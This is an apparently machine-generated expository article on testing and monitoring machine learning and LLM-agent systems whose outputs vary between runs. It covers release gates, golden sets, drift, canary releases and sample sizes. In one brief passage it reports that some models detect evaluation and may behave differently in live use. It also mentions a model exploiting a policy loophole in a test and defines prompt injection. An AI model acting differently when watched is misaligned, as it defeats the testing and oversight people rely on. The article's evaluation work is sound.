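# Testing and monitoring machine learning systems whose outputs vary from run to run

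## Why outputs vary and what the system's lifecycle includes

A machine learning system is software built around a model, a mathematical function whose parameters come from data instead of from a programmer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) counts everything around the model as part of the system too: the data pipelines that feed it, the servers that run it, the application that uses its output and the people who operate it. Such systems estimate house prices, filter spam and answer customers' questions. Some work as agents, in which a model takes several steps and uses tools, such as a web search or a database, to complete a task. Engineers test these systems before release and monitor them afterwards, as with other software. Both are harder here because many of these systems are non-deterministic, meaning they can give different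 outputs for the same input and settings.

A large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, can give different answers to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent an LLM the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It used the setting that should always select the most probable next word, but received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At the 103rd, 992 went on to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

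An ordinary software test runs a function once and asserts that the result equals an expected value. An assertion that the answer contains "Queens, New York" would have passed 992 times here and failed 8 times, although Queens is in New York City and both answers are right. Accepting either wording would fix this, but not the worse problem that a single run can't show how often a system is right. A run is one complete execution on one request. Suppose an assistant answers a question about refunds correctly in 80% of runs, and a new version does so in 95%. Testing each version once will show no difference between them 77% of the time, and 4% of the time the worse version will pass while the better one fails. Because each run is a single draw from a distribution, the quantity to test is a success rate, and testers must separately work out how many runs they need to estimate it.

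### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation is deliberate random sampling. At each step an LLM assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the software skips the draw and takes that token. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* illustrates this with the sentence opening "The sun is shining and the sky is". At 0.1 the likely ending is "blue", while at 2.0 the endings include both "blue" and "listening to old radio static".

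Engineers who run the model themselves can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, to make the draws repeatable without lowering the temperature. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* document this for SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for serving LLMs. Customers of hosted models have less control than they used to, and with some models they can't turn off sampling by lowering the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature and two related sampling settings. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many providers, lists no temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra while its reasoning mode is on.

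Setting the temperature to 0 would not remove all the variation. Anthropic tells developers that even then results "will not be fully deterministic", and the Feynman experiment ran at temperature 0. The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for LLMs. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, the sum rounds to 1.0, and it rounds to 1.0 again after 0.0027 is added.

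The order of operations can change between two identical requests because the batch changes. A server processes requests from many users together, and its calculation routines split up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Given the same complete set of requests, the server would return the same outputs. A single user cannot see or control the other requests, so from that user's side the system is non-deterministic. Yuan and colleagues point to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), whose scheduling can alter the sequence of operations. Thinking Machines Lab quoted that explanation and found it incomplete, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

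Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect, but they matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the difference in log-probability between the top two candidates at 2.6 million positions. It was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and moving the model to another type of GPU typically shifted it by 0.06. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text and the rest can diverge. If each token changes with probability p, an answer of L tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is 63% for p = 0.001 and L = 1,000. Long chains of reasoning are therefore the most likely to diverge. Cooper and colleagues compared three GPU types and found that between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test,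 gave different text on at least one pair of them.

A model's text can vary between runs without changing its answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server, and the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). The effect can be larger on harder problems. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across hardware and batch settings, though the test set had only 30 problems.

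### What removing it costs

Routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch remove this source of variation. With such routines, all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical, but the routines are slower. In a separate timing test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds took 55 with them, or 42 with a better routine for one of the steps. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to 34%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests on a shared server needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their solution is to generate text at full speed, recheck it in fixed-size blocks only for the requests that need it, and redo whatever does not match.

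The newest reported slowdowns are much smaller. Xin and colleagues report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into the serving programs. Their method fixes a few choices for each installation and tunes them to the expected traffic. Its guarantee of repeatable output holds only while the model, software version and hardware stay the same. Using 32-bit FP32 instead of BF16 makes flips rare even across different hardware, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles both memory use and running time.

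Whether exact repeatability is worth paying for depends on the purpose. Gond and colleagues argue that evaluation, auditing and automated testing need repeatable answers, while creative work benefits from variety. Exact repetition helps engineers replay failures and keeps them from mistaking numerical noise for a regression, a loss of quality caused by a change to the system. But it is weak evidence of quality, because a repeatable system can return the same wrong answer every time. A slightly reworded question is also a new input, so it may get a different answer.

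### Changes around the model

Tools and surroundings also change between runs. An agent that searches the web today may receive different pages tomorrow, and one that reads a stock database will find different quantities. Even a plain prompt can change unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one model, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical set-ups received different inputs, and up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between GPUs in tests that otherwise showed no divergence. The divergence disappeared when they fixed the date. Engineers can do the same for tools by replaying stored responses, which takes little effort but gradually makes the test environment less like the real one. Stored responses don't work in live use, where the tool has to fetch current information.

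Retraining replaces the model itself. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two training runs on the same data normally produce different models. LMSYS and the developers of the training program slime made two runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, produce identical curves. This required deterministic settings throughout the training software, including for how GPUs exchange partial sums. Reproducible training helps a team tell whether a change in the training recipe made a difference, but it does not keep behaviour constant once new data comes in, which is usually the reason for retraining. A team can reliably avoid this kind of change by never retraining, but the model then becomes outdated.

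A provider can also change a model while a team is renting it through a programming interface (API). Cohere, a model provider, warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed". OpenAI has attached a fingerprint to its responses that identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration, and has said that it may update the numerical configuration a few times a year. A changed fingerprint is a useful warning, but Microsoft, which also offers the seed and fingerprint, says that some variability is "not uncommon" even when both match. In OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* describes the seed as deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another. A team can rule out silent updates by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and fixing every version, but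 it must then pay for the hardware and can't use models that are available only through an API.

### Repeatable systems that still get worse

A system with repeatable outputs still needs monitoring. For example, a simple statistical model that estimates house prices from floor area, location and age gives the same house the same estimate every time. If mortgage rates rise and prices fall by a tenth, the model keeps returning last year's figure without crashing or producing an error message. The cause is drift, a change over time in the inputs, in the outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

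- **Drift in inputs.** A valuation service that used to handle suburban houses starts to receive mostly city flats. The distribution of the inputs, P(x), has moved away from the training data.
- **Drift in outputs.** The average estimate creeps up from month to month. The distribution of the model's predictions has changed, perhaps because the inputs have, perhaps because of a fault in the data pipeline.
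- **Drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers.** After the rise in mortgage rates an identical house sells for less. The inputs may look just as before, but P(y|x), the distribution of the true price y for a house with features x, is different.

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, call these data drift, label drift and concept drift. Many statisticians, however, use "label drift" for a change in how common each correct answer is, which can happen without any change in the predictions. The ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome against which an output can be judged. For a house price estimate, it is the sale price, which is often not known until months later, so engineers look for earlier signs in the inputs and outputs.

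### Four stages and the measurements in them

Naveed and colleagues divide the work on a machine learning system into development and operations. Dividing it more finely into design, pre-production, runtime and improvement makes it easier to see who decides what, and when.

During design, a team decides what the system is for, what counts as a correct output, and how much variation is tolerable. For example, it might let the wording of a greeting differ from run to run but not the amount of a refund. The team also decides what data the system will record, since nobody can later examine a step that left no record. In pre-production, the team builds and tests a version, then decides whether to release it. Many teams make this decision with a release gate, a set of thresholds that a version must meet before it goes into service. The thresholds often apply to results on a golden set, a curated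 collection of test cases with agreed answers or scoring rules.

Runtime begins when the system does real work, even for a few users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, includes "at least partial working operation" in the period after deployment, so a trial on 1% of customers falls within that period. During runtime, the team decides whether to leave the system running, restrict what it may do or return to an earlier version. During improvement, the team decides what to change (the data, the prompt, the model or the surrounding code) and which failures from live use to add to the golden set. The changed version then goes back to pre-production.

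Offline evaluation scores a system on stored or simulated cases. It is the main kind of evaluation before deployment, but a team can run it at any time, for instance on last week's requests. Online evaluation scores the system on live traffic. Often there is no ground truth yet, so an automated grader supplies the score. This is a program that scores another system's output, and it is often a language model itself.

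Monitoring means collecting and checking measurements from a system in service to detect unwanted behaviour. Online evaluation can supply some of these measurements. Others, such as response time, error counts and cost, don't measure whether an answer was right. These operational measurements can detect much of the unwanted behaviour in conventional software. Naveed and colleagues explain in the 2026 review that they are insufficient for machine learning systems, because such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. An agent's final answer may look fine even after the agent has called the wrong tool or taken an unsafe step.

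Observability is the degree to which recorded data let engineers work out what a system did and why. Suppose monitoring shows a refund assistant's success rate falling from 94% to 88%. If the team kept only the final answers, it knows little more than that something is wrong. If it kept traces, which are linked records of every step in a run, it may find that the order database has started returning empty results. It is fairly common for a team to have good monitoring but poor observability, so that it detects a problem but can't explain it.

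### From software testing to MLOps

Much of this practice is older than the current models. Rao and colleagues trace it to the effort in software development to "shift left", or move quality checks earlier through automated tests. By their account, the field was converging by 2008 on DevOps, which combines development and operations in one process for building, releasing and monitoring software. MLOps later extended this to machine learning, where data and models change as well as code, and monitoring has to cover more than whether the servers are up. Companies have since proposed LLMOps for language models and AgentOps for agents. Rao and colleagues caution that the inherited tools cover only a small part of the monitoring an advanced AI system requires.

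People disagree about where in this cycle most of the effort should go. Some argue that teams should rely mainly on tests before release, because controlled, repeated trials can find failures before they affect users. Others argue that teams should rely mainly on observing live use, because no set of test cases can reproduce real requests, changing data and working tools. A third view is that testing and monitoring should form one continuous process, in which tests determine what to monitor in service and failures in service become new tests.

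## The case for relying mainly on tests before release

If a team does not look for failures before release, its customers will find them. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without systematic tests wait for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has got worse. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) say in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a failure is orders of magnitude cheaper to fix when it turns up in a realistic test environment than in live use, although they give no figures.

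The case for testing before release is stronger for agents, because some of their actions are irreversible. A chatbot can correct a wrong sentence in its next message, but returning to an earlier version of an agent does not restore the only copy of a file it deleted or retrieve private data it emailed to a stranger. Even a small live trial can do damage. If a company tries a new agent on 500 customers, with one request each, and the agent cancels the wrong contract in 2% of runs, about ten people will lose a contract.

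Tests before release also allow a fair comparison of two versions. Both can receive the same requests, starting data and tool responses, so any difference in results comes from the versions or from chance. When live results change from one month to the next, the cause may instead be a change in the customers or what they wanted. An A/B test, which assigns live users to versions at random, also makes a fair comparison, but it gives some users the worse version. It may also need months to collect enough examples of a rare situation that testers could set up a hundred times in an afternoon.

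### An early scoring system at Google

*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, turned these ideas into a checklist of 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with 7 points in three sections and 1 in monitoring scores 1.

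One of the infrastructure tests is a release gate. After training, and before the model handles real traffic, an automated system "must either bless the model or veto it". Breck and colleagues recommended two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold might require an error rate below 5%, and an incremental one might allow a change of less than 1% from the previous release. A team needs both, because five releases that each add 0.9 percentage points of error would each pass the incremental check but together raise the error rate by 4.5 points. Breck and colleagues also recommended separate thresholds for important groups of users, since overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy in one country falls by half.

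Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about the checklist. No test on it was used by more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that produced its model's inputs was completely untested, and another realised that it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country.

Most of these systems made predictions that someone could eventually mark right or wrong, such as whether a user would click on an advertisement. An agent that talks to customers can do its job correctly in many different ways, so the tests it must pass before release need to accept all of them.

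### Building a gate for an agent

For example, a publisher might use an agent to cancel subscriptions. The agent's six tools let it look up a customer, read the terms, cancel a subscription, issue a refund, send an email and hand the conversation to an employee.

**From requirements to cases.** "Handle cancellations correctly" is too vague to test. Anthropic recommends writing each case so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The publisher's team might specify that the agent cancels only the subscription the customer names, and only after the customer confirms. Access continues to the end of the paid period, and refunds are available for 14 days after payment. In one case, a customer has a newspaper and a magazine subscription, paid for both on 1 June, and asks on 21 June to cancel the magazine. The magazine should end on 30 June, the newspaper should continue, and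 the customer should get no refund and one confirmation email.

Each case also needs a reference solution, a worked run that passes every check, to prove the task is possible. Anthropic warns that a task is usually broken if a strong model fails it in every one of many runs. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public test of coding agents, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the script had to be in one particular place to pass the checks.

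Anthropic suggests starting a golden set with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Before launch, a team can use the checks it already does by hand, and after launch it can add cases from its bug tracker and support queue. The set should also include cases where the agent should take no action. For example, a customer who asks "What happens if I cancel?" wants information. If the tests cover only real cancellation requests, tuning the agent to pass them may make it cancel too readily.

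Golden sets need maintenance. Breck and colleagues warned against "golden tests", which train a model partway and compare it with a stored earlier model, because engineers tend to update the stored file blindly whenever the test breaks. A golden set contains agreed answers instead of old outputs, but it can become unreliable in the same way if people change the expected answers just to make failing cases pass.

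**Properties of every valid answer.** The agent may phrase its reply in many ways, but every correct reply in the magazine case gives 30 June as the end date and promises no refund. Ordinary code can check both. Properties such as politeness usually need an automated grader, which makes errors of its own. A test can also check the steps the agent took. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman give the example of asking an agent about today's weather and checking that it searched the web, however it worded its answer. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because an agent may take an unexpected but correct path.

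Metamorphic testing changes an input and checks whether the new output relates to the original output as expected, which is useful when nobody can specify the exact output. Rewording the magazine request or adding typing errors should leave the result the same. If the customer names the newspaper instead, the agent should cancel the newspaper and keep the magazine. If the request comes on 10 June, the result should include a refund. The tester compares success rates over repeated runs. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of this kind that use paraphrases, dialect and misleading context, and measure how far the success rate drops. However, the expected relation can hold even when both answers are wrong, since an agent that never cancels anything will respond identically to every rewording.

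Comparing the database before and after the run catches that agent, as well as one that writes "Your magazine is cancelled" without having cancelled it. The test lists the permitted changes, and any other change is a failure. This can be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The publisher would have to decide whether it wants its agent to use loopholes, and write the test case accordingly. The comparison can also miss misconduct that doesn't change the database, such as reading another customer's records, so the test has to check the trace as well.

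For the magazine case, the checks together might permit and forbid the following:

| Part of the run | May vary | Must not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Wording, length, tone within house style | A wrong end date or a promised refund |
| Steps | Reading the terms before or after looking up the customer | Cancelling before the customer confirms |
| Conversation | Number of clarifying questions | Repeating a discount offer that the customer has refused |
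| Final data | Reference number, time of the change | Any change to the newspaper subscription or to another customer's account |

**Simulated users and tools.** Testers usually have another language model play the customer. They give it a character and a goal, and it can lose patience, change its mind or refuse to confirm. The agent works on a copy of the database, which the test software resets after every run. Testers can also make the tools fail on purpose. For instance, the cancellation tool might cancel a subscription but return a time-out error, and a good agent would check the subscription's status before trying again. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* proposes measuring the share of these failures that an agent handles properly.

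Testers can replace the model too. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes feeding prepared model responses to the rest of the system, which makes the test repeatable. This helps find faults in the surrounding code but provides no evidence about what the real model will do.

**Thresholds.** With 40 cases and five runs of each, the publisher has 200 runs. It might block the release if any run contains a forbidden action, or if fewer than 95% end in the correct state. The rules differ because a single forbidden action proves that the version is capable of it, while a single clumsy conversation is little evidence of how often such conversations occur. Finding no forbidden actions is weaker evidence, since an action with a 1% chance per run would not appear in any of the 200 runs about 13% of the time. If customers need the agent to work every time, the team can set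 the threshold on pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs passes three in a row only 42% of the time.

Engineers disagree about how strictly to block changes. In a training course, Anthropic shows a gate that requires every case to pass, but notes that a suite of 20 to 50 cases may set a lower threshold. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change on single runs, which are noisy, and prefer to track pass rates across large batches. Their approach suits ordinary quality checks better, because if each of 50 cases passes 99% of the time, an acceptable version will fail an all-must-pass gate in about 40% of attempts. An absolute block still makes sense for forbidden actions, and the team can decide how many runs it needs for the rest.

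The team reruns the test suite after every change of model, prompt, tool or data, including changes that look harmless. The Anthropic course gives an example from an insurer whose coding agent works from a file of written instructions. Someone shortens the file and removes a line that forbids logging the contents of responses, which seems redundant because another safeguard already keeps fields marked as personal out of the logs. In the next test, the agent logs a whole response, including an unmarked free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. One of the five checks in that case fails, which blocks the change, and the line goes back in. The suite also runs every night, so it can detect a change that the model's provider made without telling anyone.

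### The Australian government's standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) separates informal testing from formal testing, in which an agency fixes the version under test and uses the results to decide whether to deploy it. Agencies must keep formal test data separate from development data and give testers some independence from developers. They must also define how a test passes or fails. For non-deterministic systems, this includes considering repeated runs with thresholds, metamorphic tests, and comparison with a reference system, such as an earlier version or the manual process that the AI will replace. Under the standard, each agency chooses its own number of runs and thresholds.

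The Digital Transformation Agency calls the traditional software approach to regression testing "insufficient" for AI systems, because a small change to ordinary software may have limited consequences, while a step change in an AI system's test data or parameters can be significant. It suggests running two versions on the same historical data, comparing versions in an A/B test, and checking for any decline in accuracy, fairness or other key measures. The agency recommends this testing ("should") but requires trials with a range of end users in realistic scenarios ("must"). An A/B test in a real-world setting exposes real users to the new version, so not all of the recommended regression testing happens before release.

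In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) released an addendum on agents. Its testing chapter, *Evaluate*, requires agencies to check whether an agent chooses the right tool, passes accurate parameters to it and stays within its access limits. For the publisher's agent, that would mean testing whether it calls the cancellation tool with the magazine's number rather than the newspaper's.

### What open-source projects test

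Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined how far agent developers do such testing. They selected 157 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) in May 2026. Each project connected a language model to at least one means of acting, such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. Reviewers went through each project's code, documentation, settings and tests, and recorded the ways the agent could act, the safeguards on each, the tests, and the situations in which the agent might reach something sensitive. They had to support every label with evidence visible in the project's files.

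Of the projects, 137 (87.3%) had conventional software tests, and 95 (60.5%) had tests related to security or safety. About half, 78 projects, had some way of evaluating the agent's behaviour, such as a benchmark or a simulated attack. Only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In prompt injection, text in a web page or file steers the agent away from what its user wants. Safeguards were much more common than these tests. For example, of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation.

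These figures show that tests exist, but not whether they work. Companies may also keep tests outside their public files, so the study could understate how much some teams test. The reviewers developed their categories as they went along and did not calculate how often they agreed. These problems make the exact percentages less certain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 87.3% and 5.1%.

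Dai and colleagues recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test that fails when someone removes the safeguard. The publisher could check its own suite by switching off the confirmation step and running the tests. If they all still pass, the suite does not test that step.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a similar, large-scale study of ten widely used agents. It concentrated on the code that processes the model's output, for instance by turning it into a tool call. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines of that code. The tests caught 33.6% of the artificial faults that the researchers inserted into it. The share caught ranged from under 4% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 71% for the coding assistant Kimi Code.

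Xiong and colleagues then built a program to generate better tests, which found 122 real bugs in the latest versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted their paper. This is good evidence for testing before release, since it shows that some failures reach users only because nobody ran a test that would have found them. But the new tests detected only 43 of the 250 past bugs in a separate collection, while the best competing test generator detected 2.

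### The objection that no test set is complete

Customers can ask for anything, in any words and over any number of messages, so no golden set can cover every case. Teams also can't easily tell when they have tested enough. Huo and colleagues point out that developers have no accepted measure of test coverage for agents, since counting the lines of code that the tests run does not capture the different ways an agent may combine its tools. The Digital Transformation Agency and Breck and colleagues both favour extensive testing, but the agency concedes that full coverage "may be challenging and not viable", and Breck and colleagues wrote that offline testing, "however extensive", could not guarantee good performance in live use. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, reject the idea of a one-time test gate before deployment, because a provider may update the model afterwards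 and a system that passes today may fail tomorrow.

Supporters of testing can reply that a gate is useful without covering every request. The publisher's customers can write an unlimited variety of messages, but its agent has only six tools, and the team can list the worst things it could do with them. The team can then test many ways of provoking each forbidden action. It can also enforce some limits in ordinary code, for example by making the cancellation tool reject any call without a recorded confirmation. A conventional test can verify that rule, which applies however the customer phrases the request. Badagi and colleagues themselves recommend quality gates after every change to code, model or prompt. They argue that the purpose of testing is to reduce uncertainty and set limits on failure, since nobody can prove such a system correct.

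A gate can also stop failures from recurring. In the procedure Anthropic teaches, the team responsible for an incident in live use writes a test for it, and that test stays in the suite permanently. If a later change brings the same fault back, the suite has a good chance of catching it before customers do. It may still miss a fault that appears in only a few runs.

This reply works best for risks that the team has already thought of or experienced. A system that passes its tests may still fail in live use, and new test cases often come from failures that customers have already run into. If the agent cancels the wrong subscription and nobody reports or notices it, the failure never becomes a test case.

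## The case for relying mainly on observation of live use

People who favour live observation expect some failures to get past any set of tests. They would therefore release each version to a few users first, watch what happens and roll it back quickly if it goes badly.

The harm from a bad version depends on how many requests arrive, what share of them the version handles, how often it fails and how long the team takes to withdraw it. Testing before release reduces the failure rate, gradual release reduces the share, and good monitoring shortens the time. Suppose the publisher receives 500 cancellation requests a day, a new version of its agent fails on 20% of those it handles, and the team takes two days to withdraw it. Then 200 requests go wrong if the version handles every request, and 10 if it handles only 5%.

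### What machine learning engineers reported

An early statement of this view appears in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with 18 engineers who ran live models for chatbots, self-driving vehicles, finance and other uses. One engineer said they had no good idea "how the model is going to behave in production until production". A later version of the paper (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the remark for its title, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*.

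In ordinary software, engineers can list many of the likely bugs and write a test for each, but most of the bugs in these interviews were one-offs. One engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from the text used by a language model. Another found that half the values in one data field had been missing for a long time. These different bugs often had similar symptoms. Several engineers described accuracy that was much lower immediately after release than in testing. A team that watches for this gap can catch bugs that nobody thought to test for.

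Some of these gaps come from data leakage, in which a model learns from information that it won't have in service. For instance, a model that predicts late payments might learn from a field that staff fill in only after a payment is late. Tests on stored records, where that field is already filled in, would give excellent results even though the field would be empty in live use.

Ten of the 18 engineers said they released models in stages and evaluated them at each stage. When a model failed in service, engineers switched to an older or simpler version, or retrained it on recent data. One chatbot team added a rule that removed any suggested reply containing a time of day, because the model guessed opening hours.

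Many of the engineers still wanted to check changes as early as possible, and one said that the company would "much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad". Shankar and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and open calls, so the study is good evidence of how experienced engineers explain their methods. It can't show how common the methods are or how well they work.

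### The official reasons for monitoring

In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues give three reasons to monitor AI systems after release: to confirm that they work reliably in real conditions, to notice outputs nobody foresaw, and to find unexpected consequences of using them in new settings. They also note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so these models may behave differently in live use. If so, more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem.

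The report draws on three workshops in 2025, whose participants included specialists from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on a review of 87 papers. The researchers sorted the participants' statements and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. For the publisher's agent, the categories might look like this:

| Category | Question | Possible measurement |
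|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of cancellations that end in the correct state |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Share of customers who ask for an employee |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain another customer's records |
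| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Refunds that break consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers fail to cancel more often |

Workshop participants also described practical problems, including a lack of agreed standards, missing ground truth and high costs. One warned that most people would ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users would respond, so the feedback may be skewed. The report leaves open who should do the monitoring. It calls evaluation before release "valuable" and presents monitoring as a necessary complement, so it does not support replacing tests with monitoring.

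### Releasing a version in stages

A cautious team can begin with shadow running, in which the new version receives copies of live requests and the team records its answers without showing them to users. The current version still answers the users. The 2026 paper *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends shadow running for high-risk uses and points out that it lets a team check accuracy and safety without risk to patients.

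Shadow running can find faults that tests in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. In each repetition, shadow running found 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 departures from policy that sandbox tests had missed. The retry faults appeared only under live timing conditions.

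The method is harder with an agent that talks and acts. The publisher can't let the shadow version cancel real subscriptions, so its cancellation tool must return a simulated response. Once the shadow version's reply differs from the one the customer received, the customer's next message no longer fits the shadow conversation. Shankar and colleagues describe a similar limit for recommendation systems, since users can't click on suggestions they never see.

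The next stage is often a canary release, in which a small share of users receives the new version while the rest, the control group, keep the old one. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, this requires ways to deploy the change to part of the service, evaluate it, and use that evaluation in the release process.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes releasing new versions to 1–5% of traffic while watching error rates, customer ratings and how often the agent hands a conversation to an employee. For changes to a prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing them on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and returning to the old version immediately if results decline.

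The team can automate the return, or rollback, by setting limits in advance. Software then compares the canary with the control group and switches users back if the results cross those limits. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 for the tool's automatic score, and tells teams to adjust it to their own traffic. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rollback triggers for agents, such as a jump in rule violations, an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls.

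Restoring the old model may not be enough. If a new version converts documents into numbers differently and the team has rebuilt its search index to match, the old model can't use the new index. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends recording and restoring the whole configuration, including the data processing and indexes the model depends on. Even then, a rollback can fail. In the experiments on embodied agents, about 78% succeeded when the sensors were noisy.

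A randomised A/B test usually follows a canary release and is larger. The publisher would keep each customer on the same version throughout and compare the results after a fixed number of cases. An A/B test can show which version gives better results, whereas a canary release mainly checks whether something has broken. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that the company fully released a change only if it produced a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. In November 2026, InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* reported that the monitoring company Datadog had added a way to compare agent versions on real traffic.

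Conventional software offers some evidence that staged release helps. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Machine learning makes such trials harder. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a team often releases a retrained model because its data are changing. The data may continue to change during the trial, and the new model may have learned from the same corrupted data that caused the problem.

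### How many live cases a comparison needs

A canary release can quickly reveal a large failure but not a small decline. Suppose the old version fails in 2% of cases and the team wants to know whether the new one fails in 3%. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. In a test that looks for a difference in either direction, the value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For failure rates of 2% and 3%, each group needs about 3,800 cases.

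If the publisher divides its 500 daily requests equally, the test takes about 15 days. If 5% of traffic goes to the new version, the test needs fewer new-version cases, about 2,400, because the control group is so large, but collecting them takes about three months. A rise from 2% to 10% is much easier to detect and requires about 135 cases in each group. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* accordingly describes the canary stage as a check for catastrophic failures, such as a fivefold increase in crashes, and leaves finer comparisons to later stages with more users.

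Comparing rates of rare failures requires far more cases. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 cases in each group, which the publisher would need more than two and a half years to collect. A service with a million requests a day could collect them in half a day. Relying on live observation is therefore much more practical for large companies than for small ones, at least for rare failures.

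These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the team learns whether each one succeeded. Teams often have to wait for that feedback. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that it sometimes never came and otherwise arrived at least two weeks late. Another said that putting one new idea through all the stages took more than three months.

### When users like a bad version

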